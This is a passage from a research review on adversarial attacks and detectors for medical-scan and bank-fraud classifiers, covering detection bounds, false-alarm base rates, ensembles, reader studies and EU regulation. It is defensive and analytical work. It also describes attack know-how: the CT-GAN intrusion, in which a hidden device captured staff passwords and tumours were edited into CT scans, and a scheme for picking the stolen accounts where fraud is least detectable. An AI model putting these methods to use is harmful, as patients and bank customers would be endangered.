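Tan and colleagues tested GAMER on real falsified transactions from a wave of attacks in January 2023 that had doubled the company's rate of losses. Over two months of data, GAMER's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 67.5% higher than that of standard methods for making models robust. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.67 or from 0.20 to 0.34. The fraudsters had adapted to the company's earlier system and not to GAMER, so the test used a fixed attack rather than an adaptive one.

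## Mathematical limits on detection

A test with adaptive attacks covers only the attacks someone thought to run, so a detector that passes may still fail against a better attacker. Some limits on detection are mathematical and don't depend on the attack.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, though the classifier would be far too slow to use. Noticing that someone has altered a scan seems easier than diagnosing the altered scan correctly, but the proof limits this advantage to a factor of two in the size of the change.

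In the theorem, a detector f either gives a diagnosis or rejects the scan, written ⊥. Its robust risk is

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

Here x is a clean scan, y its correct diagnosis, x̂ an altered version of the scan and d the distance between x and x̂. The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The detector fails on a scan if it rejects or misdiagnoses the clean version, or if at least one altered version within distance ε of it gets a wrong diagnosis. A detector that rejects everything therefore fails on every scan.

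The classifier receives a scan x̂ that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2, and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a diagnosis, the classifier returns it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the scans within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's diagnosis of that scan, or guesses if there is none.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on the clean scan x. The search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different scan x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

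$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

A robust detector gives every input within ε of x either the correct diagnosis or none. Since x′ is within ε of x and the detector gave it a diagnosis, that diagnosis is correct. The classifier can therefore fail only on scans where the detector is not robust, so its error under attack is no higher than the detector's robust risk.

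The search is what makes the classifier too slow, because even a small budget allows far more altered images than any computer could check.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". A receiver who gets 011 knows that something went wrong, because only 000 and 111 are valid. The code can detect up to two errors this way, but it can correct only one. The receiver would read 011 as the nearest valid message, 111, which is wrong if the sender sent 000 and two digits flipped. In Tramèr's comparison, clean scans correspond to valid messages and adversarial examples to messages with errors.

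### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes of ε. The detector rejects any input that has a neighbour within ε/2 to which the classifier gives a different answer. Suppose the detector accepts an attacked scan x̂ that is within ε of the clean scan x. The midpoint between the two scans is within ε/2 of each. The classifier must give the midpoint the same answer as x̂, or the detector would have rejected x̂. Because the classifier is robust to changes of ε/2, it must also give the midpoint the correct answer for x. The answer for x̂ is therefore correct.

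This detector's robustness lowers its accuracy on clean inputs, because it rejects those close to the classifier's decision boundary. Its clean accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is 46% accurate under attack, so it would yield a detector for twice the attack budget that correctly handles at most 46% of clean photographs.

Results for certified defences, whose robustness is proved rather than tested, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a certified classifier that had 39% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a certified detector that had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the accuracies fell to 33% and 32%.

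Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, set out to make certified detection fast enough for real use. Their detector measures the gap between the model's two highest scores and rejects every input where the gap is small. If the scores can change only at a known maximum rate as the input changes, a small attack can't both change the model's answer and produce a large gap. On CIFAR-10, with a network designed to have such a limit, the detector provably caught every successful attack up to a set size, but it also rejected many clean photographs.

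| Budget (Euclidean distance) | Clean photographs rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

An L2 attack budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each value by about 2.3 grey levels. In a hospital, a detector that rejects scans when the model's top diagnosis has only a small lead would probably reject many from borderline patients, even without an attack.

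With a more robust classifier, the detector rejects fewer clean inputs, as the theorem would suggest. On an ordinary network, a version of the detector without a full guarantee rejected 93.6% of clean photographs at a budget of 0.5. After adversarial training of that network, the detector rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks tested.

### A plausibility check for published detectors

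The theorem makes it possible to compare a new detector with the much better-tested literature on robust classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr used the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ \ge\ 1 - \text{false-alarm rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{model's error on clean inputs}$$

If a detector's results hold for every attack within ε, there must be a classifier that is at least as accurate against attacks within ε/2. For 12 of the 14 detectors, including the best-known statistical ones, the implied classifier was far better than any that existed. The first, second and fourth budgets in the table are Euclidean distances, and the third limits the change to each value.

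| Detector | Images | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. The likelier explanation for their results is that most had tested only fixed attacks. Even an adaptive test can produce an implausible result. One paper reported that its detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits at ε = 8.9, with false alarms on up to 20% of clean images. But 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an image of a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large could turn one digit into another.

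Two detectors passed the check, with implied accuracies of 66% and 30% where the best classifiers reached 79% and 55%. Passing shows only that a result is possible. The noise-based detector for medical scans would also pass. In its chest X-ray test, it missed 6.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean scans, and the diagnostic model misdiagnosed 10.7% of clean scans, so the bound gives an implied accuracy of about 80%. The attacks changed values by at most 0.01, so the implied classifier only needs to withstand changes of up to 0.005. Li, Pan and Zhu's adversarially trained model already reached 86.4% accuracy against changes of that size, although on a different type of scan. The objection to the noise-based detector is that the attacks used to test it stopped too early, which the theorem can't reveal.

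The check does not work for many medical detectors because their developers report only an AUC. Tramèr left out such detectors because an AUC alone gives no useful bound.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out good detectors. People can recognise slightly altered images, which suggests that robust classifiers are possible and, by the theorem's converse, that robust detectors are too. A slow classifier could also conceivably be much more robust than a fast one, which would make an impressive detector less surprising. Tramèr doubts this because classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already produce models that classify every training image correctly under attack but still fail on many new images.

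The theorem also concerns only attackers who find the worst change within a set distance. A detector could fail this standard and still stop most criminals, who may not know it exists. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, add that the theorem does not cover attackers with limited computing power, inputs that are not small changes to a clean one, or detectors that compare alarm rates across whole batches, such as one an insurer might use to compare one clinic's scans with everyone else's.

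For that setting, they prove that every classification task a computer can learn efficiently enough has either an attack that beats every defender who has much less computing power (roughly the square root of the attacker's), or a defence that beats every attacker at the same disadvantage. The proof does not establish which of the two exists for a particular task, such as reading chest X-rays.

These results are about classification, where a model chooses from a list of answers. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), detecting an attack and correcting the answer are equivalent in classification, but detection is provably harder than correction for some generative tasks. Writing a medical report might be one of those tasks.

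The first half of the theorem can handle frozen fields in financial records, because records that differ in a frozen field can count as infinitely far apart. But it requires changes to be reversible. Suppose a customer can add purchases to a card history but can't remove them. The history contains a grocery purchase and a train ticket, and the customer adds a book to mislead the model. The classifier would look for the original history by removing a purchase. It might remove the train ticket, leaving groceries and a book. The customer could not have produced that history from the original by adding purchases, so the detector's guarantee doesn't cover it.

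The converse, which derives a detector from a robust classifier, needs a point halfway between the original record and the altered one, and often no such point exists. Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but no card is halfway between Visa and Mastercard. If the attacker may change one field, the theorem would require a classifier that is robust to changes of half a field. Every classifier meets that requirement, because no two records differ by half a field, yet most classifiers clearly don't yield a reliable detector of one-field changes. Rules that link fields create the same difficulty. When an applicant changes a loan's amount and its instalment together, the record with only one of the two changed is invalid, so a classifier that is robust on valid records may misclassify it.

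### The cost of rejecting an altered scan

Tramèr's definition never penalises a detector for rejecting an altered input, however tiny the alteration, so a detector can score well while rejecting images that have barely changed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports a detector for handwritten digits that had a robust accuracy of 75.5% at ε = 0.4 and rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. For 99.3% of the digits, however, some change of 0.02 or less made it reject the image. An attacker who wanted to overwhelm a radiology department could use such changes to send nearly every scan to a doctor.

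Chen and colleagues extended the theorem to detectors that must answer correctly when the change is small. Suppose the detector may reject only changes larger than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. With the best choice of settings, it can be built from a classifier that is robust to changes of size

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

When α = 0, this reduces to Tramèr's ε/2. When α = 1, the classifier must withstand the full budget, so rejection no longer helps. If the detector must diagnose scans correctly up to half the budget, the classifier must withstand three quarters of it.

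Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used the theorem to design a defence. Their model trains on the incoming unlabelled test images as well as its usual data, then rejects any image close to its decision boundary. Under their strongest adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier that neither rejected images nor trained on them. The best classifier at ε = 4/255 scored 79%, so the result passes Tramèr's check. An insurer that processes claims overnight might be able to retrain a model on each batch, but an emergency department could not.

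### How many alarms are real

A detector can have low error rates and still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all the inputs it sees are clean. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attacked} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The noise-based detector averages a 94.8% detection rate and a 3.0% false alarm rate. If 1 scan in 10,000 has been attacked, a million scans include 100 attacked ones, and the detector catches about 95 of them. It also flags 3.0% of the 999,900 clean scans, or about 30,000, so only about 0.3% of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 attacked scans would add just five true alarms and barely change that share.

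Nobody knows the real base rate, so it makes sense to try several. An insurer auditing a suspicious group of clinics might expect attacks on 1 scan in 100. A stricter threshold also changes the result, but few papers report how much it reduces detection. In the table, the 80% detection rate at 0.1% false alarms is hypothetical. The last two rows use real results from *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), where a second network checks the first network's answers on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack.

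| Detection / false alarms | Base rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.8% / 3.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| 94.8% / 3.0% | 1 in 100 | 9,480 | 29,700 | 24% |
| 80% / 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 80% / 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 21.5% / 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| 21.5% / 1.0% | 1 in 100 | 2,150 | 9,900 | 18% |

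At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught 38.8% of the same attacks, so the stricter threshold eliminated nearly half of these detections. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught only 1.4% of attacks of another type, which it had not seen in training. This is barely better than flagging images at random.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for systems that detect network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) criticises the field for still lacking a clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate. The formula gives an answer for any base rate. If 1 scan in 10,000 is attacked and a detector catches 94.8% of attacks, it can flag only about 1 in 10,500 clean scans for half of its alarms to be real.

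Even checking that a detector meets this standard would take roughly 32,000 clean scans without a single false alarm, whereas the noise-based detector's chest X-ray test used 624. So many are needed because, when a detector raises no false alarms on n clean scans, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is still about 3/n.

In a clinic, a false alarm takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient's result, and repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each alarm, the 30,000 alarms in the first row take about 2,500 hours, or 26 hours for every attack found. A fraud team can respond with less work, for example by sending an automated message that asks the customer to confirm a payment. But holding a genuine payment may annoy a customer, and some alarms need an investigator.

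Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss the response would prevent, exceeds the cost of responding. When about 0.3% of alarms are real, the loss must be more than about 317 times that cost. If an automated message costs $2 in staff time and customer annoyance, it is worthwhile when the average attack would cost more than about $630. A $30 investigation is worthwhile only when the average attack would cost more than about $9,500.

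*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that a defence against fraudulent calls may be allowed more false alarms if it prompts a callback before a large transfer than if it blocks routine calls. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest calls. If 1% of calls are attacks, 47.6% of the calls it interrupts are attacks. If only 0.1% of calls are attacks, it must wrongly interrupt no more than 0.1% of honest calls to keep that share at about 47%. A given detector's AUC would be the same at either base rate. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. A hospital insurer could do this by running its detector only on scans that support expensive claims.

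Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If both had the noise-based detector's error rates and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 90 of the 100 attacks and only 900 clean scans, so 9% of alarms would be real. But two detectors that look for unusual scans will probably flag many of the same clean scans.

### How much an ensemble can gain

The benefit of combining diagnostic or fraud models also depends on how much their weaknesses differ. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, measured this using the cosine of the angle between the models' gradients. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, in which case a change to the input that raises one model's loss also raises the other's. It is 0 when the gradients are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

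Simple geometry shows how much this can help. Suppose K models have gradients of equal length, every pair has the same cosine c, and the attacker's change is small enough for the losses to rise in a straight line. A change of fixed Euclidean size can then raise all K losses at once by at most this fraction of what it could do to a single model:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}}$$

If the models' gradients all point in the same direction (c = 1), the ensemble adds nothing. If they are at right angles to each other (c = 0), fooling all five models in an ensemble takes a change about 2.2 times as large as fooling one. If the ensemble uses a majority vote, the attacker has to fool only three, which takes a change 1.7 times as large. Even unrelated models therefore offer limited protection against an attacker who knows them all. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a change five times larger was still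 invisible on photographs. Negative cosines would help more, but accurate models have to respond to the same signs of disease, so their gradients probably can't point in opposite directions everywhere.

Kariyappa and Qureshi jointly trained five networks with a penalty for similar gradients, then tested the ensemble on CIFAR-10 against attacks prepared on a separate ensemble of the same design. Under the strongest attack at ε = 0.03, accuracy rose from 8.6% without the penalty to 50.0% with it. At ε = 0.09, it rose only from 3.2% to 11.7%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. The tests did not include an attacker with access to the defended ensemble's gradients.

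Variety is useful to attackers as well. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, analyse attackers who prepare an input on several stand-in models. If the loss is the squared error, the average loss over all the models an attacker might face is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(f_\theta(x)-y)^2\big] = (\bar f(x)-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

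where f_θ(x) is one model's prediction and f̄(x) the average prediction. The first term grows as the attack pushes the average prediction further from the truth, and the second as the models' predictions spread out. An attacker wants both to be large, though raising one tends to limit the other. The analysis favours using more stand-ins and more varied ones, and experiments with 54 models supported this. In the bank-transaction tournament, attacks prepared on a neural network barely affected boosted trees, and the reverse was also true. An attacker who prepared each change on both kinds of model might remove much of that protection.

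## What is known from hospitals and banks in operation

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how often attacks happen, which a laboratory test can't measure. Evidence from working systems could help, but people use the phrase "AI attack" for several different crimes. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records commits a data breach, which doesn't affect the diagnostic models. A forged payslip, or a computer-generated X-ray of a patient who doesn't exist, is a fake document, which can deceive a clerk or a doctor even where nobody uses a model. Neither is an adversarial attack on a model, though some cases fit more than one description. For example, a tumour edited into a real scan can deceive both the radiologist and the model.

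Even the cases that do involve models can be demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks, mainly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and looks for reasons each might pose little risk. One is that academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes on a production system, and it isn't clear who would want to do it for real. Another is that the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

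In a demonstration, Cartella and colleagues got six of 44 altered transactions past a live fraud detector. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which an attack cut the precision of the fraud detector at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, from nearly 90% to as low as 20%. Commercial detectors are evidently vulnerable, but neither experiment measured how often criminals exploit them.

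### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They could not identify any real attack crafted by computing gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that people trying to evade software that monitors networks for intruders don't have the model's parameters and can't easily query it, so their most practical attack is a change that requires no knowledge of the model.

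Evidence about real attackers comes largely from outside medicine and finance. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* lists material from three case studies, including 100 phishing pages and a contest in evading phishing detectors. But researchers have seen similar behaviour in fraud. The fraudsters whom Tan and colleagues observed in 2023 bought accounts and falsified fields, and doctors' offices have learned by trial and error which billing codes insurers accept.

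If real attackers compute no gradients, the usual fixed-attack scores are as unrealistic as adaptive ones, because PGD aimed at an undefended model also needs gradients. A lack of gradient-based attacks in practice would therefore not justify testing only with fixed attacks.

Trial and error on a live system is also inherently adaptive. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline. When a fraudster submits a payment, the result depends on the model, the filter and the validity rules together. If the payment goes through, the fraudster has got past all of them, perhaps without knowing that the filter existed. However, the fraudster's lack of access to gradients suggests that white-box results describe a stronger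 attacker than most banks are likely to face.

A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none happen. If faint noise made a diagnostic model miss a cancer, the scan would look normal and the hospital would probably blame ordinary error. Banks eventually discover most large losses, but Lunghi and colleagues note that confidentiality keeps fraud researchers from sharing their results.

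### Altering scans inside a hospital

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test in a working hospital. The researchers wrote software that adds signs of lung cancer to CT scans or removes them, then showed, with the hospital's permission, how an intruder could gain access to the scans.

The software chooses a place in the lung, cuts out a small cube around it, blanks the centre and uses one of two generative networks to fill the gap. One network was trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across and adds something that looks like cancer. The other was trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm and leaves a healthy-looking lung. Resizing the cube blurs it slightly, so the software adds noise to match the rest of the scan before pasting the cube back. The training data came from 888 publicly available scans.

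Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 scans without telling them that 60 were altered. They then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The table shows the share of altered scans that the radiologists misdiagnosed.

| | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 99% | 94% |
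| After the warning | 60% | 87% |

These figures are from the paper's introduction. The results section gives higher ones (99.2%, 95.8%, 70% and 90%), which fit if the team counted an AI model as a fourth reader that the attack always fooled. The detailed counts differ slightly from both. In those counts, the unwarned radiologists missed 81 of 90 removed cancers (90%), and the AI model, which had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer, missed 26 of 30 rather than all of them. These differences don't change the overall picture, but the results after the warning rest on only five scans of each kind.

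A cruder attack failed. The team automatically pasted copies of real nodules into ten scans, and one of the same radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The copies cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern.

To reach the scans, the team waited at night until cleaners opened the doors of the radiology department, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. Installation took 30 seconds. They hid the device under a floor panel and could control it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. Within ten minutes, it had captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

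The intercepted scan was of a medical dummy, so no patient was at risk. The scanner sent it across the network twice, and both copies were readable, including one that was supposed to be encrypted. The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". An online search also found 1,849 medical image servers exposed to the internet.

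An intruder in that position could add faint adversarial noise instead of a tumour, but would need the diagnostic model or a good stand-in for it, which adding a tumour does not require. Most of the defences tested on medical models would do little against an added tumour, because a filter that removes faint noise will not remove a 14 mm nodule.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend having the scanner digitally sign each image. The standard file format for medical scans already supports this, though they had never seen a hospital use it. Changing even one pixel afterwards invalidates the signature, however normal the altered scan looks, so an attacker can't get round it by studying a detector. Signing would not catch a dermatologist who alters a photograph before submitting it from the clinic's computer, unless the camera had signed the image and the insurer checked the signature.

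### Whether radiologists notice

Human review is the usual fallback when a detector raises an alarm, or when a hospital has no detector. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested human review on mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They trained one network to remove cancerous tissue from the images and another to insert it, then tested an AI model and five breast-imaging specialists on the altered images.

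The AI model had detected 44 of 74 cancers. After the alteration, it missed 42 of those 44. It had also correctly classified 319 healthy images as cancer-free, but adding cancerous tissue made it classify 209 of them as cancer. Overall, the attack reversed 69.1% of the model's correct answers.

The radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and said whether each was real, but did not have to make a diagnosis. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed alongside, and judged 440 new images. The table shows each radiologist's results before and after this training.

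| Experience | Altered images identified | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved after the training. The one with 13 years caught more altered images but also rejected half of the real ones, and the least experienced reader got worse. Zhou and colleagues still think that better training could help. The readers judged images one at a time, without the patient's history or earlier scans, which might reveal a fake in a hospital. But they were looking for fakes, which a busy radiologist normally doesn't do.

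Two studies from 2026 tested wholly artificial X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described one in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Seventeen radiologists from six countries judged 264 images, half of them made by AI. When asked whether anything seemed unusual about the images from ChatGPT, but not told that any were fake, only 41% of the radiologists recognised that AI had made some of the images. Once they knew, their accuracy averaged 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and experience made no difference. Four general-purpose AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the same task.

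In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer image generators from OpenAI and Google to make fake chest X-rays. Four radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real X-rays. They caught 56.1% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a real X-ray of a healthy person. The latter are closer to what an intruder with access to a patient's scan could produce.

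Radiologists who question images as often as these did would be unreliable at screening for fakes. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, they would question about 169 real ones for every fake they found. Comparing images side by side helped, but a hospital that has the original can find the alteration without a radiologist.

Neither study involved an attack on a deployed model, but together they show how much easier it has become to make a convincing fake. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had to train two networks of their own, for 26 hours each, whereas Wang and colleagues sent written requests to commercial services. Evidence from 2022 about which attacks criminals consider worth the effort may therefore go out of date quickly.

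Zhou and colleagues suggest that an expert may easily catch an attack that uses faint noise, because the model's diagnosis will not match what is visible in the image. This should work if the radiologist reads the scan independently. It gives no protection where an insurer approves claims automatically, and little in borderline cases.

### What a card fraudster can observe

A bank's fraud detector is harder to attack than most researchers assume in their experiments. Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works for the payments company Worldline, describe the obstacles an attacker faces. They analyse how these systems operate but don't measure how much each obstacle reduces fraud.

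Feedback reaches fraudsters late, because investigators may block a card after its payments have gone through. Suppose a fraudster makes five successful payments with one card, and the card stops working the next day. Any of the five could have caused the block, so the fraudster learns little about which payments the model flags. The delay can still help a fraudster who only wants the money, since the goods may already have shipped.

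Each card also allows few attempts, because automatic checks block a card that is used too often. If each of the roughly 160 early refusals in one *FRAUD-RLA* simulation had cost the fraudster a $20 card, the first 300 attempts would have cost $3,200. A criminal group with thousands of cards could afford this, but someone with ten cards would run out after ten refusals.

A fraudster can't see all of the model's inputs. One common input is the recent rate of fraud at the payment terminal, which neither customers nor criminals know. Others depend on the card's history, so results from one card are a poor guide to the next. The fraudster also can't revise a payment after seeing the bank's response, the way most attack programs revise an image.

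Banks retrain their models as customers' habits change, so a fraudster who has spent a month learning what one version accepts may have to start again with the next. Retraining can also help attackers, who might submit harmless-looking payments to influence the next version. Lunghi and colleagues think this is usually impractical because banks process so many genuine payments every day, but new models often give a lot of weight to recent data, which makes it somewhat easier.

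Investigators can notice things that no model checks, and a fraudster can't query them. But their time is limited, and an attacker could trigger false alarms to keep them busy.

These obstacles all shrink as the attacker's budget grows. With an unlimited supply of cards, a fraudster could use each one once and, if the bank later blocked a card, know which payment had caused it. The fraudster could also collect enough results to copy the model before the bank retrained it. Lunghi and colleagues say nobody has worked out how many cards would make the threat realistic. In the bank-transaction tournament, attackers who couldn't see the opposing models lowered the AUC by only about 0.05, which suggests the number of cards may be large.

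A criminal can avoid some of these limits by stealing accounts instead of cards. Doytshman and colleagues consider a criminal who has taken over many customers' shopping accounts, for example with malware that steals passwords, and can read their purchase histories. The criminal trains a stand-in detector on those histories and tests simulated frauds against it to see how much money would get past it on each account. The criminal then trains a second model to predict this amount from a customer's past behaviour, and uses it to choose which accounts to rob.

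They tested the idea on more than three million purchases by over 500,000 customers of a real online shop. Between 92% and 98% of the payments designed to fool the detector got past it. Choosing the accounts with the highest scores raised the amount stolen by 30% compared with choosing at random. For cruder payments, which the detector caught more often, the gain was 166%. (The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 54%.)

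The frauds were simulated, and the stand-in had the same basic design as the detector it imitated. Judging by the tournament, this shared design probably made the attack look stronger than it would be against an unfamiliar system. The shop's detector also examined purchases in overlapping groups of ten, so a payment that passed at first could still raise an alarm when it was examined again with later purchases.

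A bank can calculate the same scores and use them for defence. It could ask for a second form of identification on accounts where fraud is hard to spot, or set a lower alarm threshold for them. This leaves most customers unaffected, whereas making the whole model more robust usually makes it somewhat less accurate for everyone.

Lunghi and colleagues worry about this trade-off. A bank that underestimates adaptive fraudsters leaves itself open to them, while one that overestimates them accepts daily false alarms and missed ordinary fraud for protection it doesn't need. Without knowing how common adaptive attacks are, a bank can't tell whether protection is worth a loss like the 4% to 7% that Melo and colleagues measured.

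### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will soon require some developers to address adversarial examples, whether or not attacks are common. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. Technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err.

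The article does not name any particular test or require testing against adaptive attackers. A developer could put a filter in front of a diagnostic model, report high accuracy against PGD attacks on the model alone, and argue that this was appropriate. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that argument. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could settle the question.

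The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a dermatologist who retouches a photograph or an applicant who misstates an income is authorised to submit the input. The later wording on adversarial examples has no such limit, so it may well cover these cases. The article accepts backup systems for handling errors and faults, so an ensemble of diagnostic models might qualify even if its members share a weakness.

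These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Cobalt, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness and 2 August 2028 for AI built into medical devices. Cobalt's examples don't include fraud detection, so a bank would have to check whether the article applies to its fraud model.

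Cobalt attributes the delay to technical standards and Commission guidelines that are still unfinished. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the provisions with machine-learning research and identified shortcomings that they hope the standards will address. If the standards specify which attacks a developer must run, they will affect defences in hospitals and credit departments more than the wording of the article will.

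## What literature reviews and evaluation guidelines say

Whoever writes the EU's standards can base their test for defences on detailed guidelines that researchers published in 2019. Reviews since then suggest that few studies of medical scans or financial records follow these guidelines.

### How many studies test a defence

In February and March 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases for papers that mentioned adversarial attacks or examples together with "tabular data". They found 853 papers, of which 22 introduced a new attack and met the other criteria. They found another 31 by following citations and searching Google Scholar. Of the 53 papers, 19 focus on computer security and only five on finance.

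All 53 papers measured how well their attacks worked, but only 19 tested them against a defence. Another 15 acknowledged that defences matter, and the remaining 19 ignored them. The review doesn't report how many of the 19 papers that tested a defence adapted the attack to it. This hardly matters for most of them, because 18 used adversarial training, which has no separate filter to bypass, so running PGD on the retrained model already takes the defence into account. The review describes only one study that used a detector, which protected a computer network.

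Most of the papers made some effort to produce valid records. The attack left certain fields unchanged in 33 papers, used only allowed values in 38, and addressed rules that link fields in 28, but only 13 papers did all three. Even 13 may be too high, because nearly half of the 28 relied at least partly on indirect methods, usually a generative model trained to imitate real records. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke a rule.

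Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues' *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) started from two earlier surveys and collected 16 peer-reviewed papers published from 2018 to 2021.

| | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Ghamizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tabular models | Chest X-rays |
| Papers | 53 | 16 |
| Tested any defence | 19 | 7 |
| Adapted the attack to the defence | Not counted | Not counted |
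| Applied all three kinds of record rule | 13 | Does not apply |

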